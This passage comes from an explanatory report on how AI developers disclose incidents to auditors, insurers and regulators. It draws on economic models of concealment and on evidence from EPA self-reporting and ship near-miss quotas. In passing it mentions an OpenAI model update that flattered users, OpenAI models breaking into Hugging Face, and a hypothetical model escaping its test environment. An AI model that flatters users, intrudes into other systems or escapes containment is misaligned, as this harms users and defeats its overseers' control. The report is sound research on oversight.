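Published reports, by contrast, contain real cases. The institute listed eight reports from OpenAI on people who had misused its models, and two from Anthropic. Many of the cases involve propaganda campaigns or hackers, and the reports describe how the company caught them and closed their accounts. The reports are useful to other companies and to researchers, but they also make the company look good, since each case ends with it stopping somebody else's wrongdoing. The institute had no way to compare these cases with the ones a company noticed and left out, or with failures of the company's own models.

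Some of the evidence came from the companies' answers to a survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had held at least one full emergency drill. OpenAI described a real case in which it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI's answer is more informative because outsiders had seen the problem and could see that the company had fixed it. But it also shows how a company can use a resolved incident as evidence that its procedures work.

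There is no evidence that any company has selected or staged incidents to improve its grade on this indicator. The grade probably matters too little to motivate that. A company that wants a better grade can write a policy, which is easier than inventing an incident and carries no risk of exposure.

### How audits treat a period without incidents

Business customers often ask for an outside audit before they trust a supplier with their data. Two common frameworks are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and SOC 2, a report in which an accountant assesses a service company's controls over security and related matters. Auditors using either framework check whether the company has a working process for dealing with problems, and neither framework sets a target number of incidents.

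For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor assesses whether each control worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test the incident response control, the auditor normally picks some incidents from that period and checks whether staff followed the procedure. If the company says it had none, the control never operated, so the auditor can't test it this way and usually notes that in the report. The auditor can still check that a written plan exists, and the company may offer the record of a drill.

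An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 has more evidence to examine, because the standard also requires internal audits and corrective action when the company breaks its own rules. There will usually be some problem on file even if no incident has occurred, and the auditor can follow it from discovery to repair.

Under either framework, one minor incident with complete paperwork may look better than none. A customer would read that the auditor tested the response and found nothing wrong, rather than that there was nothing to test. This gives a company a small incentive to log a trivial event as an incident, or even to provoke one, but no incentive to log a serious one, which might show that other controls had failed. Accepting a well-run drill as equally good evidence would remove most of that incentive.

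It is unclear how strong the temptation to stage an incident is in practice. There appears to be no documented case of an AI company doing so for either kind of audit. A large company has some minor security event almost every year, so it has no need to make one up. Selective listing is the more likely problem, because the auditor usually draws the sample from a list the company keeps. If a serious incident is missing from the list, the auditor could test every entry and find nothing wrong.

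### The White House accord

Audits of frontier developers are about to become more common. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
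2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord neither rewards good audit results nor penalises bad ones, so any credit it gives is for the process. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

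Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for standards on controls and for board reviews. The auditors will therefore be hired before the standards they are supposed to apply are due. Both the auditors and the companies that hire them will have some influence over what counts as a working control.

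Incidents are hard for such an auditor to judge because one event can count both for and against the company. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment, and staff notice within an hour and shut it down. The containment control has failed, but the detection and shutdown controls have worked. An auditor who stresses containment would mark the company down, giving it more reason to hide the event. One who stresses the response might give credit, and the company would then gain by showing many small escapes that it caught quickly. Neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mention a duty to give the auditor a full list of incidents, so the company may be able to choose which events the auditor considers.

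The accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably help its business, but the question is fair. The first audits have not happened yet, so nobody can have gamed them.

### What insurers want to know

Insurers have the most direct reason to care about past incidents, because they pay for future ones. A car insurer asks about previous accidents and charges more to drivers who have had several. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach will not work well for AI agents. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. A firm's losses from two years ago came from much simpler work, done by models it may no longer use.

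The report recommends that insurers ask about an applicant's safeguards, its governance and how well its staff understand AI. Insurers should also test the systems, or require tests, and use the scores to set premiums. The report calls these scores "quasi-actuarial data", meaning that they stand in for the loss history insurers lack. Many of the contributors work for insurers and brokers, so the report is a good guide to what part of the industry wants, but it is a proposal. Most AI risk still falls under policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that were not written with AI agents in mind.

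If an insurer based premiums on test results and did not ask about incidents, a firm could not lower its premium by hiding an incident or inventing a small one. It would instead have a reason to do well on the tests, whether by making its systems safer or by tuning them to the tests.

The record would still matter indirectly. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use existing audit reports to speed up their decisions. If an auditor sees only the incidents a company chose to list, the insurer will unknowingly rely on an incomplete record. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool incident data in a shared database, which would be only as complete as policyholders' reports.

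AI insurers probably differ in what they currently ask about past incidents, since Trout and colleagues still list standard application forms among the things the industry needs to develop. Insurers that do ask have a check that league tables and public indexes lack. After a large claim, an insurer has the money and the motive to investigate, and it may be able to refuse payment if it finds that the firm lied about an earlier incident. Trout and colleagues propose encouraging insurers to require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, which would strengthen this check. The check could deter a firm from hiding an incident that resembles one it might later claim for. It would do much less about serious incidents that hurt only people outside the firm who never sue, because those may never lead to a claim.

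## Why a firm would disclose small incidents and hide serious ones

A firm that discovers an incident nobody outside knows about can disclose it or hide it. Disclosing it may drive away customers, bring lawsuits or attract a regulator's attention, though it may also earn the firm credit for openness. Hiding it harms the firm only if somebody finds out, and then the firm faces the consequences of both the incident and the cover-up.

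Economists have modelled choices like this for polluters, company managers and salespeople. Nobody appears to have tested their models on AI companies. The models also describe a firm that cares only about its own costs, and some real firms will behave better than that.

### The firm's choice

Let L be what the firm loses when outsiders learn of an incident, and b the credit it gets for disclosing the incident itself. A firm that discloses therefore loses L − b. If it hides the incident, outsiders find out with probability p, and the firm then loses L plus a penalty F for having hidden it. F can include fines and lost trust. Hiding costs p(L + F) on average, so the firm discloses when

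L − b ≤ p(L + F)

If a small incident has L = 1 and b = 5, in millions of dollars, disclosing it brings the firm a net gain of 4. Hiding it can't bring any gain, so the firm discloses it whatever the values of p and F.

Suppose a serious incident has L = 100 and earns no credit for disclosure. If p is 20% and F is 200, hiding it costs 0.2 × (100 + 200) = 60 on average. That is 40 less than disclosing it, so the firm hides it. The credit for small incidents doesn't affect this choice, because the firm gets that credit either way.

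The firm would disclose the serious incident if p were at least a third, since a third of 300 is 100, or if F were at least 400, since 20% of 500 is 100. A credit of 40 would also be enough, but few assurers will want to reward a firm that has had a disaster.

Even without any credit, a firm may disclose small incidents and hide serious ones if the penalty for hiding (F) is the same for both. With p at 20% and F fixed at 200, the firm discloses incidents that would cost it up to 50 and hides anything bigger. If F is instead always twice the cost of disclosure (L), the firm discloses only when p is at least a third, whatever the size of the incident, so at 20% it hides them all. A credit of 0.4 is then enough to make it disclose the small incident, so the assurer needs to offer far less than 5.

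The chance of discovery, p, also depends on whether the incident has a victim outside the firm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company that could have gone public. If p were 50%, hiding the serious incident would cost 150, and the firm would disclose it. But if a model escapes its test environment and never leaves the developer's own network, no outside victim can complain, so firms have the strongest reason to hide serious incidents of this kind.

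A record of small incidents can change both p and F. If an auditor looks less hard because of the record and p falls from 20% to 10%, hiding the serious incident costs 30, and the firm would not disclose it unless F reached 900. But a firm known for openness may have more trust to lose. If that raises F from 200 to 500, hiding costs 120 and the firm discloses. It is unclear which effect is larger for AI companies.

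A firm that gains 4 from every small incident would also like to have more of them. It benefits from inventing one if the expense and the risk of exposure together come to less than 4. An assurer can mostly avoid this problem by keeping b below L, so that a firm is never better off for having had an incident.

### Making it cheaper to own up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how a regulator should treat people who report their own harmful acts. In their model, people who report always pay a sanction, and people who don't report pay a larger one only if the regulator examines them. People report when the smaller sanction is no more than p times the larger one. This is the same as the firm's condition, with L − b as the smaller sanction and L + F as the larger one.

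In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator does best by making the penalty for hiding an incident as heavy as possible and setting the penalty for disclosing it at p times that amount, where p is the probability that a hidden incident is discovered. For the serious incident, this cuts what the firm loses by disclosing from 100 to 60, so the firm discloses. It has no more reason than before to be careless, because it expects to lose 60 whether it hides the incident or discloses it.

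The regulator also saves effort because it does not need to examine firms that report. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 firms have had a serious incident, and the regulator examines a fifth of the firms that report nothing. It examines 200 firms if none report, but only 160, a fifth of the remaining 800, if all 200 firms with incidents report.

In practice a regulator may not be able to cut the cost of disclosure that far. The regulator in Kaplow and Shavell's model controls the whole sanction, but much of what an AI company would lose depends on customers, investors and courts. If only 30 of the 100 is a fine, waiving it still leaves a cost of 70, and the firm hides the incident.

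Kaplow and Shavell also considered acts of differing severity, which is closer to the problem of incident records. If the regulator never examined people who reported minor acts, anyone who had done something serious would report a minor act instead. The regulator therefore has to keep examining people who report minor acts, and it should punish lies as heavily as it can. The only people it need not examine are those who report the most serious acts.

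Under their formula, reporting a minor incident should barely lower a firm's chance of being examined. If the sanction for reporting a serious incident is 60 and the heaviest possible sanction is 300, the regulator should examine 20% of firms that report nothing and 19.7% of firms that report a minor incident costing them 1. The model does not allow a firm to gain by pretending it had only a minor incident, but if doing so brought a net reward of 4, the same reasoning would raise the 19.7% to 21.1%. In that case, an assurer who rewards reports of small incidents should check the firms that make them slightly more often than the firms that report nothing.

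Each person in this model commits at most one act. An AI company may have hundreds of incidents, so a true report of a small incident is even weaker evidence that the company has had no serious ones.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why many people don't report in practice. The reduction in the sanction for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the sanction or the risk of discovery, or not realise that they have broken a rule. Some people also know that discovery is unlikely in their own case.

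That last reason matters especially for AI companies, because a developer knows far better than a regulator who else could have noticed an event. Suppose half of all serious incidents have outside victims. If outsiders would discover 60% of those and 10% of the rest, the average is 35%, just above the one-third threshold in the example. A regulator who looked only at the average would expect firms to disclose everything, but firms would hide the incidents without outside victims.

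Auditors' mistakes weaken the incentive further. If an auditor examines a fifth of firms but misses a hidden incident half the time, the chance of discovery is 10%, and hiding the serious incident costs 30. An auditor who samples only from a list that the company keeps could easily miss hidden incidents more often than that.

The reduction in penalty should also depend on when the firm comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the larger the reduction should be. By the same reasoning, a company that discloses an incident after a journalist has called about it deserves much less credit than one that discloses before anyone suspects.

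### What a tidy record is worth as evidence

An assurer should trust a firm with a good-looking record less if many bad firms have one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much less.

A tidy record lists small incidents, each with a cause and a fix. Suppose that half of all firms are candid and half conceal serious incidents. Suppose also that 90% of candid firms have a tidy record but only 30% of concealing firms do, perhaps because the others have not made the effort to write one. Out of 200 firms, 90 candid ones and 30 concealing ones would have tidy records. An assurer who sees a tidy record should therefore raise the probability that the firm is candid from 50% to 90 ÷ 120, or 75%.

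If assurers reward tidy records, concealing firms have a reason to produce them. Once 90% of them do, 90 candid firms and 90 concealing firms have tidy records, and the probability falls back to 50%:

| Concealing firms with a tidy record | Probability that a firm with a tidy record is candid | Probability that a firm without one is candid |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
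| 90% | 50% | 50% |

By the last row, the record gives no evidence of candour, even if every entry is true. An assurer who still uses the 75% figure they calculated in earlier years will trust too many firms. The assurer may not notice the mistake for a long time, because firms are hiding the serious incidents that would reveal it.

Disclosing a serious incident that outsiders would probably have missed is better evidence of candour than giving more detail about small ones. A concealing firm could make the same disclosure only by giving up the money it saves through concealment. Asking for more detail about each small incident does not help identify candid firms if concealing firms can supply it just as easily.

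### Why silence does not give firms away

A sceptical assurer could assume that whatever a firm leaves out is bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, this scepticism is enough to make firms disclose everything, as Dziuda recounts in *Strategic Argumentation* (2006).

In a simple model of disclosure, every firm has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and any firm can prove its score at no cost. If no firm discloses, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 50, so firms with scores above 50 gain by disclosing. Outsiders then realise that the silent firms score below 50 and assume an average of 25, so firms above 25 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only firms with a score of 0 stay silent, because they have nothing to gain by disclosing.

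Milgrom applied the idea to a salesman who can prove any feature of a product to a buyer who knows how many features there are. The buyer assumes any feature the salesman skips is bad, so the salesman skips none. Incident records would work the same way if assurers knew how many incidents to expect. An assurer who knew a firm had ten incidents but saw records of only seven would assume the missing three were the worst.

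But assurers don't know the number, and silence may only mean that the firm has nothing to disclose. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. In its model, investors are not sure whether a manager has any information. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops this model. Since investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is hiding bad news, managers can disclose good news and withhold bad news.

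Suppose only three-quarters of firms know their safety score. Unravelling now stops at 33, so firms that know they score above 33 disclose and all other firms stay silent. Half of the silent firms don't know their score and average 50, while the other half know it and average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a score of 33 for every silent firm. A firm with a score of 5 therefore does much better by staying silent than by disclosing.

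Even a little genuine ignorance provides some cover. If 99% of firms knew their score, those scoring below about 9 would still stay silent.

AI companies can plausibly claim not to have known about an incident, since OpenAI really did discover some of its June incidents months late. A company that had known all along could make the same claim.

Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is costly, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If publishing its record would expose a firm to lawsuits, the firm may keep even a fairly good record private, so outsiders can no longer assume that every silent firm has a terrible one.

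### Admitting some faults to look honest

Firms with something to hide often admit to some failures, and Dziuda's model offers an explanation. In the model, an expert advises a listener who has to choose between two options. For an incident record, the expert is the firm and the listener is the assurer. The expert holds facts that each favour one option. He can prove any fact he reveals and can't invent any, but he can't prove that he has revealed them all. Honest experts reveal everything, while others, whom Dziuda calls persuaders, want the listener to choose a particular option whatever the facts are.

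An honest expert is very unlikely to have only favourable facts, so a persuader who wants to pass as honest reveals all the facts that favour his option and usually some that don't. A rational listener gives him no credit for these admissions, because a short list of faults could come from an honest expert whose option has few faults or from a persuader who is hiding many. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the good news of the first possibility exactly offsets the bad news of the second. The published version, Dziuda's *Strategic argumentation* (2011), adds that a persuader can win the listener over only by revealing enough favourable facts.

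Suppose, as a simplified example, that a quarter of firms are persuaders and that every firm is equally likely to have had any number of serious incidents from 0 to 30. A rational assurer then treats any firm that admits to ten or fewer as having had about ten, so a persuader does equally well by admitting to none, three or eight. The assurer believes a firm that admits to 15, because no persuader would admit to so many. This scepticism hurts honest firms with good records most, since the assurer treats a firm that really had two incidents as having had ten.

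Persuaders do better when they are rare. If only 1% of firms were persuaders, the assurer would take a short list to mean about three incidents, even when it came from a persuader that had had 25. Dziuda's full model shows the same pattern, with persuaders' reports becoming more one-sided and more successful as persuaders become rarer. A firm that wants to hide incidents therefore benefits from being in an industry with a good reputation for candour.

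The listener does better when she knows roughly how many facts to expect, and if she knows the exact number, the expert reveals everything. Competition can also bring out the facts. Dziuda cites work by Milgrom and John Roberts in which two experts with opposite aims reveal everything between them. Journalists and independent researchers partly act as the opposing expert for AI companies, but they can reveal only what they find.

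If any admission makes a firm look honest, the firm will admit small incidents, which damage it least, and hide serious ones. Dziuda's model does not directly predict this, because every fact in it has the same weight. The choice of which incidents to admit matters only if assurers are less sceptical than the model's rational listener.

Dziuda cites marketing research that usually finds messages with some unfavourable facts more persuasive than purely favourable ones. One advertisement for the database software dBase IV included the facts that it cost more than competing products and was worse at handling errors.

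Dziuda also suggests, without working it out formally, that a few naive listeners who take reports at face value would make mixed reports more convincing to rational listeners. A likely reason is that persuaders would leave out faults to impress the naive listeners, so rational listeners would be more suspicious of a spotless report.

An assurer who gives credit for each admission makes a different mistake. This assurer treats a small, resolved incident as a favourable fact, so a persuader will disclose as many as possible and still leave out the serious ones. The admissions may even protect the firm if a hidden incident later comes to light. Dziuda cites experiments in which people who had heard both sides of an argument were afterwards harder to sway with opposing arguments. If assurers react the same way, a firm that has admitted small faults will lose less trust, which lowers F and makes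 hiding more attractive. The experiments were about persuasion in general, though, and an assurer who learns that a firm has misled it may be less forgiving.

### Partial confessions

Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, tested how people make partial confessions and how others react to them. The experiments involved 4,167 people in the United States, according to Medical Xpress' *Telling the whole truth may ease feelings of guilt* (2014).

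In one experiment, 2,113 people predicted the results of ten virtual coin tosses and earned ten cents for each correct guess they reported. The researchers secretly tracked the tosses and found that 35% of participants cheated, typically by adding about three correct guesses. They then gave participants a chance to confess and promised that they would keep the money. Only 19% of the cheats confessed, and 40% of those admitted to just part of what they had done. These partial confessions, from only about 56 people, were more common among those who had cheated as much as they could.

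Another experiment tested whether people believe such confessions. Participants read about a man who had reported rolling a six on a die, the roll that paid the most. Some learned that he later admitted to rolling a one, others that he admitted to a five, and others that he stuck to his six. Participants were most likely to believe him when he admitted to a one, less likely when he made the partial confession of a five, and least likely when he stuck to his six.

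The Medical Xpress article also states that people judged partial confessors more harshly than those who did not confess at all. This harsher judgment can't have been about believability, because Peer and colleagues found that partial confessions were "more believable than not confessing".

These results suggest that assurers could find a firm that admits small incidents more credible than one that admits none. But they only weakly support the idea that partial disclosure is a firm's best strategy. The full confession was the most believable, and participants lost nothing by making it, whereas the firm in the earlier example loses 100 by disclosing its serious incident. The readers of the die story also knew exactly which roll was in question, while an assurer usually doesn't know that there is a serious incident to ask about.

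People who confessed partially also felt worse than those who confessed fully or not at all. Some employees who feel guilty about their company's partial disclosure may tell outsiders the rest, which would raise p.

### The incentive not to look

A firm can hide only the incidents it knows about, and it can often choose how much to know. Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that people know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study firms that must investigate to learn whether they are breaking the law. This can be a lot of work. They cite the oil company Occidental Petroleum's estimate that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four plants in Texas.

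Such an investigation backfired on the brewer Coors. An expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, revealed that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the violations if Coors had not looked for them.

The basic problem is that an investigation makes it easier for a regulator to catch the firm, for example because it leaves documents behind. Suppose a leak does 100 of harm. The regulator will discover it with a probability of 50% if the firm has investigated and 10% if it has not. The fine is 200, so a firm that has investigated expects to pay 100, which matches the harm. Investigating costs 5 and fixing the leak costs 60:

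| The firm's choice | Expected cost to the firm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and fix the leak | 5 + 60 = 65 | 0 |
| Investigate and leave the leak | 5 + 0.5 × 200 = 105 | 100 |
| Don't investigate | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 100 |

Society would gain if the firm spent 65 to prevent 100 of harm, but the firm saves 45 by not investigating. If the leak cost 150 to repair, investigating would be even worse for the firm. It would leave the leak unrepaired and expect to pay 105, compared with 20 if it had not investigated.

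Raising the fine to 1,000 for every firm would make the firm investigate, but after investigating, it would expect to pay 500 for an unfixed leak and so would spend up to 500 to prevent 100 of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging the higher fine only to firms that did not investigate. Not investigating then costs the firm an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it prefers to spend 65 on investigating and fixing the leak.

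This requires the regulator to know whether the firm investigated, which is often hard to tell. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest using what the regulator can observe: how it detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency had already begun to reduce fines for firms that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, but it excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Firms therefore got no reduction in the cases where they had the most to lose by looking for violations.

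AI developers plausibly face the same problem. An agent may take thousands of steps in a task, and a broken limit may go unnoticed unless the developer searches the logs. The search creates a list of incidents that a court or regulator could later demand. If assurers also count those incidents against the developer, it has another reason to search less. A developer that searches less can truthfully tell an auditor that it knows of no serious incidents, so the auditor should ask how hard it looked.

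## Selected, trivial and invented reports

Economic models predict that firms will disclose small incidents and hide serious ones. Evidence from American environmental regulation partly fits this prediction. Companies have disclosed thousands of paperwork violations to the regulator but few cases of pollution. In shipping, many officers invent near misses because their employers expect a certain number of reports each month. None of this evidence comes from AI companies.

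### What companies disclosed to the EPA

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Audit Policy, which reduces fines for violations that companies disclose themselves. The agency's fines have two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy. The other is punishment, and the Audit Policy reduces only this part.

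Under the terms in force from 2000, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing pays none of the punitive part of the penalty. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. A company that finds the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in that part. There is no reduction if the EPA had already announced an inspection, if the company had recently committed much the same violation, or if the violation caused or might cause serious harm.

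Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy up to 1999 with those the EPA found by its usual methods. The disclosures came to 137 cases with about 3,400 violations:

| | Companies disclosed | EPA found |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
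| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings, $527,236 in court |

Many of the disclosures resembled those of the telephone company GTE. An EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 GTE sites. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and the other 89 were missing plans for dealing with diesel spills. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that the EPA counted each battery as a separate violation.

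Three cases contained 44% of all the disclosed violations, which could distort the percentages. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, two kinds of paperwork violation still made up more than 70% of the total.

A paperwork violation can be serious, for example if the fire service doesn't know that a site stores tonnes of a toxic chemical. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore measured severity by the fines that the EPA proposed, before any discount for disclosure. Disclosed violations drew lower fines, even among violations of the same law. Under the Clean Water Act, the average proposed fine was $1,320 for disclosed violations and $12,912 for those in the agency's own proceedings. Fines are an imperfect measure of severity because the EPA also considers whether a company has already started to fix the problem, which may lower the proposed fine for companies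 that disclose.

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, counted companies instead of violations, so that one very large case could not dominate the result. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy in the two years to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that the EPA had caught breaking the law. Stretesky's report to the EPA, *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, gives the details. Among the disclosing companies, 58% had broken the law requiring companies to tell authorities and communities about dangerous chemicals, compared with 8% of those the EPA caught. Most violations of this law are failures to report.

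Larger companies were also more likely to disclose, but size did not explain the difference. After Stretesky adjusted for size, industry, region and several other factors, violations of the chemical reporting law still had about 13 times the odds of having been disclosed. Both studies found that companies mostly disclosed paperwork violations, even though they counted differently.

### Innocent explanations

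Companies may have more small violations than large ones. If 90% of all violations are paperwork errors, a company that disclosed everything would report mostly paperwork errors to the EPA. Inspectors may find a different mix because they look for pollution. Nobody knows the true mix, so neither study can rule out this explanation.

But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's figures, companies disclosed roughly 290 violations that were not about paperwork, while the EPA found almost 14,000, so there were clearly plenty more to disclose. A surplus of paperwork errors would also not explain why the disclosed violations tended to draw lower fines than others under the same section of the same law. Companies that failed to file required reports on certain toxic chemicals, for example, faced an average proposed fine of $13,103 if they disclosed this themselves and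 $19,845 if the EPA found it.

The policy itself also favours minor violations, because it excludes serious harm and does not reduce the part of the fine that takes back savings. Pfaff and Sanchirico show how the second of these affects a company's choice. Let x be the punitive share of the fine and p the chance that the EPA will discover the violation without the company's help. A company that discloses pays 1 − x of the fine. A company that stays silent pays the whole fine with probability p, so it does better to disclose when

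x > 1 − p

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Disclosure was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought the chance of discovery was more than about 2%. A hypothetical factory that saved $800,000 by not replacing a filter and faced another $200,000 as punishment would have to pay the $800,000 even if it disclosed. Disclosure would make sense for that factory only if the chance of discovery were above 80%.

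Pfaff and Sanchirico knew how the fine was divided in only seven other disclosed cases. In five of them, the savings made up 2% or less of the fine. This fits this explanation, but seven cases are too few to test it properly.

Companies have other reasons to start with paperwork. It may be cheaper to check for a missing form than to check thousands of valves for a leak. People harmed by pollution may also sue a company that admits to illegal emissions, while a missing form that the company has since filed usually gives nobody grounds to sue.

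A company might disclose mainly paperwork violations for any of these reasons without trying to mislead anyone. But whatever the company's motive, a long list of minor violations is weak evidence for an assurer.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility of a deliberate "red herring", in which a company discloses hundreds of trivial violations so that the regulator feels it has dealt with the company and inspects it less. They had no direct evidence of this, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive. But the agency did have a reason to welcome large numbers of disclosures. In 2000 it cited disclosures by about 670 organisations, covering more than 2,700 facilities, as a sign that companies were using the policy widely. Processing minor disclosures also takes up staff time that the agency could spend on finding serious violations.

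### Whether companies that disclosed faced fewer inspections

The red herring strategy works only if disclosure leads to fewer inspections. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, tested this using records of about 631,000 sites subject to hazardous waste rules. Of these, 325 disclosed a violation of an environmental law in 2001. She estimated that disclosure cut a site's chance of inspection the following year by about four-fifths on average.

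A simple comparison would not have shown this, because the sites that disclose tend to be large and complex, and inspectors visit such sites more often anyway. Stafford separated the two effects using state laws that protect disclosing companies from penalties. These laws make disclosure more attractive but give inspectors no obvious reason to visit a site more or less often. Her result depends on that assumption. Because so few sites disclosed, her estimates for particular groups are probably less precise than they look.

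Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, studied sites subject to air pollution rules. They matched 688 sites that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They also found that inspections fell after disclosure, but by much less:

| | Stafford | Toffel and Short |
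|---|---|---|
| Rules | Hazardous waste | Air pollution |
| Overall effect on inspections | About 80% lower chance the next year | 21% fewer in later years |
| Sites with a good record | Chance fell from 1.6% to 0.1% | 27% fewer |
| Sites with a poor record | Chance fell from 15.3% to 0.1% | No clear change |

The studies reach different conclusions about sites with a poor record. Stafford's results suggest that such a site could almost offset its record by disclosing a violation. Toffel and Short suggest that inspectors interpret a disclosure based on what they already think of the company. The different rules and methods may explain the difference, but neither study can settle it.

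Either reduction is large if the violation was minor. In the earlier example based on Kaplow and Shavell's model, disclosing a minor violation should lower the chance of an inspection from 20% to only 19.7%. A cut of 21% would lower it to about 16%, and a cut of four-fifths to 4%.

Lighter scrutiny might still be sensible if the companies that disclose have become safer. Toffel and Short found that after disclosure, the odds that an inspector would find no violations roughly doubled compared with matched sites. A site with the average pass rate of 85% would then pass about 92% of its inspections. But the estimate is based on only 53 disclosing sites, and Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may have been more lenient towards companies they had come to trust.

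Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a later version of the study, used a measure that depends less on inspectors' goodwill. It found that companies that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. An inspector's leniency can't prevent such a release, although the counts often come from the companies themselves. The improvement was clear among sites with good past records, but there was no evidence of it among those with worse records. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded that the reduction in enforcement seemed justified.

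These results are compatible with those of Pfaff and Sanchirico. A company that sets up a serious auditing programme may find hundreds of missing forms and also prevent some leaks. Its decision to disclose would then be a mildly good sign, even if it disclosed only trivial violations.

Disclosure could become a less reliable sign if more companies knew that it reduces inspections. Only about five in every 10,000 hazardous waste sites disclosed a violation in 2001, and about 90% of all sites had not been inspected in five years, so few companies can have been using disclosure to avoid inspectors. Stafford warns that if the EPA advertised the reduction, more companies might disclose something minor and then commit more serious violations during the "enforcement holiday".

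It is less clear whether frequent inspections encourage companies to disclose. Stafford found that sites that had gone five years without an inspection were less likely to disclose. Stretesky found no link between inspections and disclosure after adjusting for other factors. But all the companies in his comparison group had been caught by the EPA, so they may have had more attention from inspectors than most, which would make a link harder to detect.

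None of these studies shows what the disclosing companies held back. The EPA could find out by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of them. Pfaff and Sanchirico instead propose testing companies' motives for disclosing. In a few areas, the agency would credibly promise that disclosure would not affect a company's chance of inspection. If companies then made fewer minor disclosures, some of the earlier ones had probably been meant to distract inspectors.

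### Near-miss quotas on ships

The International Safety Management Code, a set of rules for commercial shipping, requires crews to report near misses to their company's managers on shore. Crews leave many unreported, so some companies set a quota, usually a minimum number of reports per ship per month.

Customers encourage these quotas. Oil companies vet tankers before hiring them, and according to Bhattacharya, many of the largest companies expect a tanker to report two to four near misses a month. They assume that a crew reporting fewer is probably not paying attention. But an operator that wants the business needs those reports whether or not the near misses happened.

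Bhattacharya recounts a meeting between a researcher and a shipping company's managers, who were sure that more near-miss reports meant safer ships. The researcher suggested that they double the reporting quota to make their ships twice as safe, and nobody answered.

A quota gives a crew reason to report too much in a quiet month and too little in a bad one. If the quota is three and only one near miss has happened, the crew has to find two more. If five have happened, it can stop after three and will probably leave out the two most embarrassing, so the shore managers see three reports in both cases.

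The easiest way to fill a quota is to report trivial things. Bhattacharya cites research on the offshore industry that found reports about spilled coffee, rotten fruit and a lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays. They were in the same databases as reports of blocked emergency exits and injuries that needed medical treatment. Somebody has to read all the reports to find the serious ones.

Some crews go further and invent near misses. Kristić, Hasanspahić and Biočić (2025), in *Reporting Hazardous Occurrences at Sea from the Aspect of Maritime Professionals*, asked 102 ships' officers, a third of them captains, how they reported:

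| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| I report near misses that did not happen, to meet company requirements | 53% at least occasionally, including 9% often or always |
| I prefer to report harmless near misses, to avoid problems with managers on shore | 46% agreed |
| I would always report a serious near miss, even if managers on shore would never find out | About 17% disagreed, 12% were neutral |
| The near-miss system improves safety at sea | 64% agreed |

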